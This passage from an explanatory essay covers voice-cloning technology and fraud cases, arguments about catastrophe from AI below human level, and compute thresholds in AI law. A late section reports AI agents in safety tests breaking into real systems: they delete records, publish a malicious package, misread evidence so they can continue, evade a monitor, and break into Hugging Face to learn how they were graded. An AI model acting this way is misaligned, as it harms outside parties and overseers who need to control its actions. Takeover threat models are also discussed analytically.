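But WaveNet was far too slow for a phone or a smart speaker. During training, the whole recording already exists, so a chip can process all its samples together. When WaveNet generates speech, it has to finish each sample before starting the next, so most of the chip's circuits are idle.

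*Parallel WaveNet* (van den Oord, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports how slowly an improved WaveNet generated speech on an Nvidia P100 chip. The network produced 172 samples a second, but each second of speech needed 24,000, so it took about 140 seconds to generate. A much smaller network could generate speech in real time, but it sounded far worse.

They solved this by training a second network that turns random noise into speech and produces all the samples at once. Training adjusted the new network until its output closely matched the probabilities computed by the original WaveNet. On the same chip, the new network produced more than 500,000 samples a second, about 2,900 times as many as the original, with no significant loss of quality. Google put it into its voice assistant.

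Faster chips would have taken much longer to solve the problem than the new method, which took 14 months. WaveNet had to become 140 times as fast just to produce speech as quickly as a person speaks. That is about seven doublings, or about ten years at the rate Nvidia's chips have improved. Even this estimate assumes WaveNet could have used all the extra speed, but much of that speed comes from doing more calculations at once, which WaveNet couldn't do. The new method still needed a suitable chip, because producing thousands of samples together saves time only on hardware that can do thousands of calculations at once.

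### Cloning a voice from three seconds

Voice cloning is speech synthesis that imitates a particular person from a recording. Early neural systems needed a lot of clean studio speech, and their imitations of new speakers were often poor. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presented VALL-E, a Microsoft system that needed only a three-second recording of the person.

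VALL-E treats speech as if it were text. A compression program converts the sound into codes. It divides each second into 75 steps and describes each step with eight codes, each chosen from a list of 1,024. The first code carries the most important information and the other seven add detail. Ten seconds of speech become 6,000 codes instead of 240,000 samples.

A language model then learns to predict these codes. A user gives it a three-second recording, a transcript of that recording and some new text. The model predicts the codes that would follow if the same speaker went on to read the new text, and the compression program turns them back into sound. When the researchers withheld the recording from the first stage of the model, an automatic score for similarity to the speaker fell from 0.585 to 0.236. With the recording, VALL-E copied the speaker's voice along with other features of the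 sound, such as an angry tone or the echo of a room.

Data made a large difference. Earlier systems had trained on at most about 600 hours of speech, while VALL-E trained on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks read by more than 7,000 people. The recordings had no transcripts, so the team produced them with a speech recognizer. Chips also mattered because there was so much audio to process, but the team used only 16 Nvidia V100s, a type of chip introduced in 2017. Suitable hardware had been available for years before anyone combined it with the compressed codes and this much speech.

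Listeners rated VALL-E's speech 4.38 out of 5 for similarity to the original speaker, and real recordings of the same speaker 4.50. On a second collection of recordings, with more varied accents, the scores were 3.81 and 4.29. VALL-E also sometimes skipped or repeated words. Its successor, *VALL-E 2* (2024), was the first system of its type to match human recordings on both collections.

Voice cloning may still handle accents poorly. In *Acoustic and perceptual differences between standard and accented speech* (2026), listeners found that clones of accented speakers resembled the originals less than other speakers' clones did, but were easier to understand than the originals. The software seems to have removed part of the accent, which helps people recognize a speaker.

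### Whether listeners can tell

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested whether listeners could tell if a voice was human and whose it was. They used voice clones of 220 Americans, made with a commercial service from ElevenLabs.

In the first experiment, 304 people heard pairs of clips and decided whether the same person was speaking in both, without being told that some of the voices were artificial. The typical listener answered "same" for every pair of real clips from one speaker, for 83% of the pairs that paired a speaker with their voice clone, and for 11% of the pairs from two people with similar voices.

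Another 300 people heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones, compared with 50% for guessing. They did better with longer clips and unscripted speech.

Other researchers have found even less difference between clones and real voices:

| Experiment | Listeners | Real voices judged human | Clones judged human |
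|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, 2025 | 300 | 67% | 39% |
| Lavan and colleagues, 2025 | 50 | 62% | 58% |
| Lavan and colleagues, 2025, repeat | 50 | 72% | 70% |
| Ivory and colleagues, 2026 | 172 | 56% | 49% |

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) made the clones in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* from about four minutes of speech per person, probably much more than Barrington's team used. They also removed breaths and other noises from all the clips. That may have made the task harder, because Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) found in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* that people who paid more attention to breathing were slightly more accurate. Ivory's team used Lavan's recordings, so the 2026 result doesn't measure any improvement in cloning since those recordings were made.

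Ivory's listeners classified 54% of the voices correctly overall, and they were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. On a scale from 1 to 5, their confidence averaged 3.83 for correct answers and 3.74 for wrong ones.

A larger experiment shows why judging identity is hard even without AI. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) collected almost 125,000 judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners took two real recordings of the same person for two different people 31% of the time, and made the same mistake with a clone and a real recording 41% of the time. People's voices vary from one interview to the next, and the differences between a clone and the real voice can fall within that variation.

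*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest score. Listeners heard the openings of imaginary scam calls and were right only 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. But the study had only 22 listeners, two AI voices and two human readers, so one stilted reader could have lowered the score a lot. The AI voices were also stock voices, not clones.

Brief training doesn't seem to help people much in telling AI voices from human ones. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had 30 Mandarin speakers listen to labeled human and AI voices for about 12 minutes, but their accuracy barely improved. Their brain activity did differ more clearly between the two kinds of speech afterward, so longer training might do more.

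It is hard to know how well these results apply to a real phone call. Most of the listeners were judging strangers' voices, and a mother might spot a fake of her son more easily because she knows his voice well. But people who are asked to spot AI voices are already suspicious, while a mother who hears her son crying on a poor line is not listening for odd breathing.

Being suspicious of everyone would not help either. If one in every 1,000 calls that seem to come from a relative used a cloned voice, a listener with the average scores from Barrington's second experiment would wrongly suspect more than 500 genuine relatives for each clone they caught.

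At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Deep Fakes* (2019), Jay Stokes of Microsoft warned that because convincing fakes exist, people can dismiss genuine evidence against them. A politician caught on tape can now say the recording is a clone, even if nobody has ever cloned their voice.

### Four cases of imitation

In March 2019, the head of a British energy firm took a call from a man who sounded like his boss at the German parent company. The caller told him to send €220,000 to a supplier in Hungary within the hour, and he did. According to The Wall Street Journal, he recognized his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice. The caller phoned again to ask for a second payment, but the executive refused because a promised reimbursement hadn't arrived and the call came from an Austrian number.

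If the account is right, software imitated the voice, while people chose the victim, invented the supplier and moved the money on to other countries. But the evidence that software was used is weak. It comes from the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, and the police never publicly identified the callers. A good human mimic could also have made the calls.

The evidence is much better for the robocall in New Hampshire. In January 2024, shortly before the state's presidential primary, thousands of Democratic voters got a recorded call that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the primary. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician named Paul Carpenter $150 to make the recording. Barrington and colleagues report that Carpenter used ElevenLabs, which offered voice cloning for as little as $5 a month. The program read out a message, Kramer planned the deception,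 and a phone company, Lingo Telecom, carried the calls.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined Kramer $6 million, and Lingo paid $1 million. In June 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of every charge of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. His lawyer had argued that the primary was only a straw poll because the national party hadn't approved it, so the suppression law didn't apply. Biden won the primary easily on write-in votes, and nobody has shown how many people stayed home because of the call.

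A much larger fraud than the one in 2019 involved video as well as sound. Early in 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong received a message, supposedly from the chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. He suspected fraud, but then he joined a video call with what looked and sounded like the officer and several colleagues, all of them fake, and he made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, or about $25 million.

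Hong Kong police believed that the criminals had downloaded real videos of the staff and added cloned voices in advance. If so, the machine was used only to prepare a recording. People wrote the script, set up the meeting, opened the bank accounts and, above all, worked out that a group of familiar faces would overcome the doubts an email had raised.

In May 2025, the FBI warned that since April somebody had been sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior US officials. The sender tried to win the trust of other officials and their contacts, then get them to click a harmful link. In June, an impostor imitated Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and writing style on the messaging app Signal and contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers. US officials said these attempts failed and were not very sophisticated. The software produced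 the messages, but a person had to know whom Rubio might contact and why those people would answer.

Of these programs, only the one used in 2019 may have needed to hold a conversation. Researchers have since combined synthetic voices with language models that can hold one. Bhatti and colleagues describe ViKing, an experimental system that made whole scam calls by itself and often persuaded volunteers to reveal sensitive information. A person still chose its goal, but the system did much more of the work than the program used in New Hampshire.

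### What the official figures count

The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 was its first to count frauds linked to AI. According to PPC Land, it recorded 22,364 complaints of such fraud, about 2% of the more than a million complaints it received, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion total.

Very little of the $893 million is clearly voice cloning. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of it was investment fraud, where the AI might have written chat messages or faked a celebrity's video. CBS News' *AI scams in Georgia and South Florida* puts losses from distress scams, the category closest to the usual picture of a relative's cloned voice pleading for help, at a little over $5 million, less than 1% of the AI total.

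The count depends on what victims tell the FBI. It leaves out people who never report a fraud and people who never realized that a voice was artificial, and the FBI thinks its figures are probably too low. But the count may also include frauds that used no artificial voice. A victim may sincerely believe they heard a perfect copy of their grandson's voice when the caller was a real young man crying.

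The average AI-linked loss was about $40,000, almost twice the average for all complaints. But investment fraud makes up most of the AI losses, and its victims tend to lose large sums with or without AI, so the difference doesn't show that AI doubles what a criminal can steal.

### Telephone fraud before cloning

Criminals impersonated people by phone long before they could clone a voice. In the traditional grandparent scam, the caller sobs "Grandma, it's me" and waits for the victim to supply a name. The Federal Trade Commission recorded about $11 million in losses in 2022 to phone callers posing as friends or relatives, mostly before cheap cloning was widely available. That is twice the FBI's 2025 figure for distress scams that used AI, though the two agencies' figures aren't directly comparable.

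Impersonators can steal large sums without AI. In 2015 and 2016, a gang led by Gilbert Chikli stole more than €50 million by posing as Jean-Yves Le Drian, then France's defense minister. They told wealthy people that France needed money to free hostages. On video calls, one of them wore a silicone mask of Le Drian and sat in a copy of his office. The gang took about twice as much as the criminals who robbed Arup using AI.

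The objection is right that cloning didn't create this kind of crime, and the official figures don't show that it has added much to the total. Reported losses of all kinds rose 26% in 2025, or by about $4.3 billion. Even if AI had caused all of the $893 million, and none of it had occurred the year before, that would be only about a fifth of the increase. An FBI agent quoted in WMAR's *You're on a hit list* thinks some of the recent growth may come from better reporting. To measure the added harm, researchers would need to know how often the same frauds succeed with and without a cloned voice, which they can't learn from complaints.

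Cloning has clearly changed who can impersonate someone. Chikli's gang needed a talented mimic, a mask and a stage set, while Kramer needed only $150. As with the cheap fraudulent calls, a lower price makes more attempts worthwhile. Cloning also lets criminals imitate voices that none of them could copy themselves. The total harm may still be small compared with other fraud, but any harm contradicts the threshold argument as it stands, which is that a machine below human level does none.

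### Detection software

If people rely on software to identify synthetic voices, it has to work during the call, before they send money. Barrington and colleagues point out that most detection techniques examine a recording afterward.

Detectors also tend to do much worse outside the laboratory. *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a test built from fakes that circulated online in 2024, found that the scores of openly available audio detectors fell by almost half compared with older tests. Commercial detectors did better, though not as well as human forensic experts. One reason is that a detector learns the flaws of the synthesizers it was trained on, and new synthesizers have different flaws. The computer scientist Supasorn Suwajanakorn says in *If It Quacks Like a Duck…*, in Communications of the ACM, that he doubts any detector will ever be foolproof, but he thinks that trying to detect fakes makes them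 less attractive to criminals.

Some banks use software to recognize customers by voice. In 2023, the journalist Joseph Cox got into his own account at Lloyds Bank with a clone of his voice. Tang and Groh explain that such systems are vulnerable because they learn to match recordings to labeled speakers, and a good clone is designed to share the features they match. A system also trained on human judgments might reject some clones that sound wrong to people.

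### Watermarks and limits set by providers

A company that sells synthetic speech can add a watermark, a faint pattern that people can't hear but software can find. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to mark synthetic audio so that software can detect it. Checking for a watermark is more dependable than looking for flaws in the audio, because the company adds the watermark on purpose.

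A watermark helps only if it survives changes to the audio and somebody checks for it. *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (2025) tested a range of schemes against many kinds of distortion and found none that withstood them all. Criminals can also choose a program that adds no watermark. The software that Yang's team used to make its clones is free and open, so users don't have to go through a company to use it.

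Providers can also check that a person has agreed to have their voice cloned. Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning companies in 2025 and found that four, including ElevenLabs, had no technical way to confirm consent. Users typically just had to tick a box claiming the right to clone the voice. The other two companies made misuse harder, for example by having the speaker read a consent statement aloud. OpenAI was stricter in 2024, when it described a model that could clone a voice from 15 seconds of speech but declined to release it widely.

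These limits also harm people who are losing their speech to illness and use the same technology to keep a version of their own voice. Requiring a spoken statement would exclude some of them, though a company could make exceptions. The requirement would have stopped Carpenter, unless he had found another service, because Biden would not have read the statement.

### Law

Two weeks after the New Hampshire calls, the FCC ruled that cloned voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automatic phone calls. A company now generally needs a person's consent before it uses a cloned voice in an automatic call to them. The ruling didn't require a new law, and the fine on Kramer shows that regulators can punish a caller they can identify. Lingo's payment may matter more, because it gives phone companies a reason to check who is using their networks.

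Kramer's acquittal shows that older criminal laws may not fit what a cloner did. Finding the cloner is a bigger problem. Investigators traced Kramer within weeks, but nobody has publicly identified the people who called the British energy firm, and many of the largest fraud operations work from countries where US regulators have no power.

### Calling back

The standard advice is to hang up and call the person on a number you already have. KRCU's *Consumer Handbook* (2026) also suggests that families agree on a secret word to use in emergencies, and warns that criminals can fake the number shown on the screen.

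Unlike the other defenses, calling back doesn't depend on how good the imitation is, so better synthesizers don't weaken it. If a caller sounds like the victim's grandson, the victim can call the grandson's usual number and reach his phone instead of the criminal's. The method fails if the criminal has taken over that number, and it is less useful if the grandson doesn't pick up and the victim pays anyway.

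No one seems to have measured how much fraud the advice prevents. There is some evidence that interrupting a fraud helps. The FBI contacts people who appear to be in the middle of a scam, and estimates that this saved them more than $200 million in 2025, according to WMAR. The estimate covers many kinds of fraud.

A question that only the real person could answer serves the same purpose as a secret word. In July 2024, a Ferrari executive got a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, down to his southern Italian accent, and wanted help with a confidential deal. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

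## Whether a system below human level could cause a catastrophe

Fraud with cloned voices and an arrest over a mistranslated greeting show that machines below human level can do harm. But both cases are consistent with a weaker version of the threshold argument, which holds that such machines can hurt people and institutions but can't cause a catastrophe.

In a catastrophe, the harm reaches a whole society, and people can neither stop it early nor repair it soon afterward. Two earlier cases each met part of this description. The flash crash of 2010 hit the whole US stock market, but most prices recovered the same day. The Horizon accounting system helped to convict people for sixteen years, but it affected only those who ran post offices.

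The most extreme kind of catastrophe is an existential one. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh defines this as human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. A war that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a catastrophe without being existential. Much of the literature is about existential catastrophe, so its arguments are often for a stronger claim than a critic of the threshold argument needs.

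### A machine that nobody can stop

The computer scientists Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, define dangerous machines by their effects instead of their intelligence. They call an AI technology prepotent if it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, counting farming and industry, and if no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to try. Their argument has three premises:

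1. A technology could become prepotent through one extreme ability, without human-level intelligence.
2. A prepotent technology would transform the Earth, and people could not stop it.
3. People can survive only within narrow limits of temperature, air, water and food, and most possible transformations would break those limits.

It follows that a machine below human level could cause human extinction, and that a prepotent one probably would unless its makers took great care.

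The first premise is the most doubtful. Critch and Krueger suggest three abilities that might make a machine prepotent: doing research better than all the world's top scientists together, manipulating whole nations into giving up their resources, and copying itself faster than people can react. A machine with either of the first two would be far above human level in much of what people mean by intelligence. Only copying clearly requires no general intelligence. They compare it to a virus, which can kill a far more intelligent animal by getting past its immune system.

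A program that copies itself quickly leaves people little time to respond. If every copy makes another copy each hour, one copy becomes about a thousand in 10 hours, a million in 20 and a billion in 30. But the growth slows once the program runs out of vulnerable computers, and people can switch computers off, though that would be very disruptive. To transform the Earth, the program would also need control of factories and power stations, or some way to spread outside computers.

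The third premise has a gap too. Critch and Krueger compare an arbitrary prepotent machine to an arbitrary planet, which would probably be unfit for human life. But engineers build what people want and test it, rather than choosing machines at random. Critch and Krueger accept that such care would lower the risk, but say they can't estimate by how much. They also wrote in 2020 that the AI systems then in use posed no existential risk, because both their abilities and uses were too limited. They show only that human-level intelligence isn't part of the definition of an unstoppable machine, not that anyone could build one without it.

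### Damage that accumulates

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two kinds of existential catastrophe that AI could cause. In the decisive kind, one abrupt event ends or cripples humanity. People usually imagine the cause as a superintelligence, a machine much better than the best human minds in practically every field. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, such a machine has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible and takes over the world's resources to do it.

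In the accumulative kind, many smaller harms weaken a society until it can no longer survive a shock. No single machine has to be very intelligent. Kasirzadeh describes the process in four steps:

1. Various AI systems cause separate disruptions, for example in markets, elections and computer security.
2. The disruptions spread, because the economy, politics and the military depend on one another.
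3. They amplify one another and leave society less able to recover.
4. Beyond some threshold, a further shock causes a collapse that nobody can reverse.

Her example is set in 2040. Fake material has made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments busy with crises at home can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

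Much depends on the third step, because societies repair damage. Suppose AI does 5 points of damage to a society each year, and the society collapses at 40 points. If people repair 20% of the damage left over from the year before, the total never rises above 25. If they repair only 10%, the same yearly damage pushes the total past 40 in the sixteenth year.

Kasirzadeh argues that AI can slow repair itself, for instance by destroying the trust people need to act together. This is plausible, but she has no measurements of it and calls for simulations and monitoring to test it.

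She also answers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. But the pandemic killed millions without causing an irreversible collapse, so it supports her second step better than her fourth.

Her scenario also relies on more than limited machines. Its AI systems maintain and improve themselves, and small laboratories use AI to create more infectious pathogens. An engineered pandemic could be a catastrophe by itself, without a slow accumulation beforehand.

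Kasirzadeh allows a weaker reading that is easier to defend, in which the harms add up to a catastrophe that people eventually recover from. Several months without electricity on three continents, for example, would be a catastrophe even if every country later recovered.

### Weapons that misread each other

In *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, the AI researcher Mark Bishop replied to Stephen Hawking, who had warned that AI would redesign itself and overtake people. Bishop thinks computers will never have all human mental abilities because they don't understand what they process, aren't conscious, and lack the insight mathematicians use to recognize a proof. But he agrees with Hawking that AI may threaten humanity, because armies could let machines without human understanding decide when to attack.

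All three of Bishop's reasons are controversial, and the one about mathematics looks weaker now that AI systems have proved famous theorems. But his argument about weapons depends only on the much safer premise that existing weapons lack human judgment. One side's weapon could misclassify a harmless event as an attack and fire. The other side's weapon could then respond, with each response triggering another before anybody has worked out what happened.

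Suppose each side's system responds to an attack with one that is 20% larger. If each response takes ten seconds, then after 25 responses, or just over four minutes, the attacks are about 95 times as large as the first. If each response were 20% smaller than the attack before it, the fighting would die out. As in the flash crash, the danger comes from how the systems react to each other, and neither has to be intelligent.

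The argument also holds only if the weapons have enough force to cause a catastrophe and nobody can interrupt them. Two groups of border drones would soon run out of ammunition. Nuclear weapons could cause a catastrophe, and a narrow warning system has already made the kind of error Bishop fears. On September 26, 1983, sunlight reflected from clouds caused Soviet satellites to report five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles.

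Nobody knows whether Soviet leaders would have launched their own missiles if Petrov had reported the warning as genuine. But his judgment depended on knowledge of what a sensible enemy would do, which the warning system lacked. If a government connected such a system directly to its missiles, a machine far below human level could start a nuclear war. This is the clearest counterexample to the weaker threshold argument, although governments can refuse to make that connection.

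### Whether a catastrophe needs a planner

Many researchers think that a catastrophe would need a machine that can plan, adapt and resist correction. A narrow system keeps doing the same thing, so people can learn how it works and block it. For example, a program that makes fraudulent calls can't invent a different fraud when a bank starts holding large transfers for a day.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, describes the kind of machine these researchers fear. It makes and carries out plans, understands how gaining power over people would help, and outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as military strategy or scientific research. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out the rest of Carlsmith's argument, which is that some of these machines would have the wrong goals, seek power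 to achieve them, and eventually take control from humanity permanently.

Carlsmith's machine has to beat people only at some tasks. It could be bad at many others and so remain below human level overall. Therefore, even if a catastrophe requires this kind of planner, it doesn't require human-level intelligence overall.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why they expect society to adjust. Organizations give a machine important work only after it has done less important work reliably. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible steals them, its owner will shut it down long before anyone lets it run a factory. Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophe from machines with the wrong goals a speculative risk,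 meaning that the true risk may be zero.

Their account fits most commercial uses of AI, but they leave out military AI, so they don't answer Bishop. They admit that regulators have been slow to deal with social media, where it is hard to prove which harms the algorithms caused. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their expectation that advanced AI will spread slowly and their view that people can control it without first giving it the right goals.

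More basically, a machine doesn't need to plan to be dangerous, because the planning can come from somewhere else. Viruses have no plans, but mutation and natural selection adapt them to our defenses. A terrorist can also do the planning and use a narrow program for a skill they lack. Kasirzadeh cites an experiment by Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses software to look for new drugs. In 2022 its researchers reported that they had reversed the software's usual aim to make it look for poisonous molecules. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000, including the nerve agent VX.

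To turn a list of molecules into a weapon, somebody still has to make the chemical and spread it, and a chemical attack usually harms only people nearby. A contagious pathogen could spread much further. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. These were general-purpose models, but they could have been dangerous in this way without human-level intelligence, just by supplying what a particular person didn't know.

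### Warnings about machines more capable than people

The best-known recent warnings concern much stronger machines. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI from human feedback, began three lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (transcript in Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). By a takeover he means that machines pursuing their own goals would control what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person fighting the US military.

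Christiano said that no model or past record can give the probability of an AI takeover, so any figure is a personal opinion. He would put it at about 50% if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the actual chance is much lower, because he doesn't expect them to go that fast, but he thinks it would stay exceptionally high even with realistic government action.

Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) adds that in September Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. Those figures imply a chance of about 6% in each of the second and third years. In November he called the previous three to six months extremely alarming. As an example of the pace, he cited a test made up of freelance jobs that take about 10 hours. In a year, AI systems went from completing under 2%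 of them acceptably to around 40%.

His forecast depends on further progress. He said that in four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton warned at the same event that superintelligence is closer than expected and that we don't know how to keep it under control, Forbes Australia reported.

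Neither warning shows that a machine below human level could cause a catastrophe. The warnings don't support the threshold argument either, since a person can think superhuman machines are the greatest danger without thinking lesser ones are safe. But they make the argument less comforting, because even a correctly placed threshold offers little protection if machines may cross it within a few years.

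### Failing easy questions and proving theorems

It is also getting harder to say which machines are below human level. In November 2026, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

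The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. But the questions came in groups of four close variants, and the researchers also measured how consistently a model succeeded across the variants and repeated tries. On that measure, these models averaged 85.8%, and the best scored 92.4%. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where longer reasoning helped much less than with text.

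The test overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the researchers kept only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. Kelly (2026), in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, also reports that models made significant progress on the test over the previous six months. But even small error rates matter in long jobs. A system that gets each step right 97% of the time, with independent errors, has only a 54% chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake.

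Kelly and colleagues contrast these failures with AI's recent successes in advanced mathematics, including its computer-checked work on the Navier–Stokes problem. Bengio and colleagues call such abilities "jagged," because a system can do some very hard tasks and fail at others that seem simple. Strictly, a machine is below human level unless it can match a typical person at nearly all mental tasks, so systems that can now do mathematics beyond almost everyone alive still count as below human level.

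Closeness to human level is a poor guide to danger. One machine could match a typical person at 95 mental tasks out of 100, but not at breaking into computers or designing pathogens. Another could match a typical person at only 40, but be better than any expert at those two. The second machine would be much more dangerous, even though it is much further from human level. A model that miscounts coffee mugs may still be able to break into a company's network, because nearly everything it needs there is text.

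### Break-ins during safety tests

Uneven judgment can also cause harm directly. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model was told to find secret information on a target machine in a fictional scenario and that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open.

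In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, an internal research model concluded that it was working on a replica of the entire internet. It stopped when it realized its mistake, but in most of Anthropic's reruns it kept attacking.

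Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

In July, Anthropic treated the cases it then knew of mainly as operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet was simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same evidence without the earlier parts of the task were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Editing the record to make this clearer didn't change the model's behavior much, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had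 pursued the task recklessly.

It found no attempt to hide evidence, no cooperation between models and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. It also believes that a properly isolated network would have prevented all four cases. But Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time in a simulated version of its case, and two newer models still did so about 30% of the time. One of Anthropic's new monitoring systems would have missed the original case, because the monitor concluded from the model's written reasoning that nothing was real.

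These cases weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's assumption that machines will prove reliable on minor work before they can do serious damage. The models reached real systems during tests meant to show whether they were safe, and Anthropic had seen no sign of such severe misbehavior in its earlier checks.

In a larger incident at OpenAI, hundreds of the company's agents got onto the internet during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano says that this and similar events caused "very small-scale harms," but that much more powerful systems behaving the same way might do irreversible damage. According to Wiblin's summary of the lectures, the incident differed from a takeover attempt mainly in that the agents didn't treat people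 as obstacles and didn't aim to take full control.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since revised some of their views. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, they maintain that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. But they now say that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem, and that AI companies should be legally liable for what their agents do.

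## Computing power as a legal measure of danger

To check dangerous models before they do harm, governments must decide which models to check. Nobody can measure how dangerous a model will be before it exists. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York therefore chose to use training compute, which a developer knows in advance.

### Why laws count operations

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue for using training compute as the legal measure. A large training run can cost tens of millions of dollars, so developers work out how much compute it will need before they start. The total is a single number that takes little effort to calculate. Developers can't easily cheat, because training the same design with less compute produces a weaker model. And because compute is expensive, a threshold doesn't affect universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler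 estimate that renting chips in 2024 cost about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26.

Large training runs are also hard to hide. An H100 chip working at half its peak speed does about 5 × 10^14 operations a second, so 10^25 operations would take about 2,600 of these chips 90 days. A company that rents out chips can see that much activity without seeing the model or its training data.

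Inspectors could do the same for a treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors count a data center's chips, go through its records of what the chips did, and rerun some of the jobs to check that the records are true. If the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a large run, the data center has kept to the agreement. But developers are getting better at splitting one run among many sites. A government that wanted to cheat would probably do that, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centers.

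Better chips make the same run cheaper, though their speed doesn't affect the count of operations. If performance per dollar grows 49% a year, the run that cost $7 million in 2024 costs about $3 million in 2026, so more developers can afford it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that 81 would exceed 10^26.

### The thresholds and what they trigger

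| Law | Training compute | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Over 10^23 | Document the model, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Over 10^25 | Also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, protect it from theft |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Publish safety information, report serious incidents |
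| New York's RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents |

The 10^23 figure comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). It applies only to models that can generate language or turn text into images or video. The 10^25 figure comes from *Article 51* of the Act. Officials presume that a general-purpose model above that figure has "high impact capabilities," meaning that it matches the most advanced models.

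The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the computing threshold, which can be before training starts. According to the Commission's *Article 52*, the developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may add a model that never exceeded the threshold. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2, 2026.

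California and New York have AI laws that use the same computing-power threshold as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, puts the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

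### Estimating the compute of three models

For large language models, the Commission accepts the rule 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the model's internal numbers) and D is the number of training tokens. The largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

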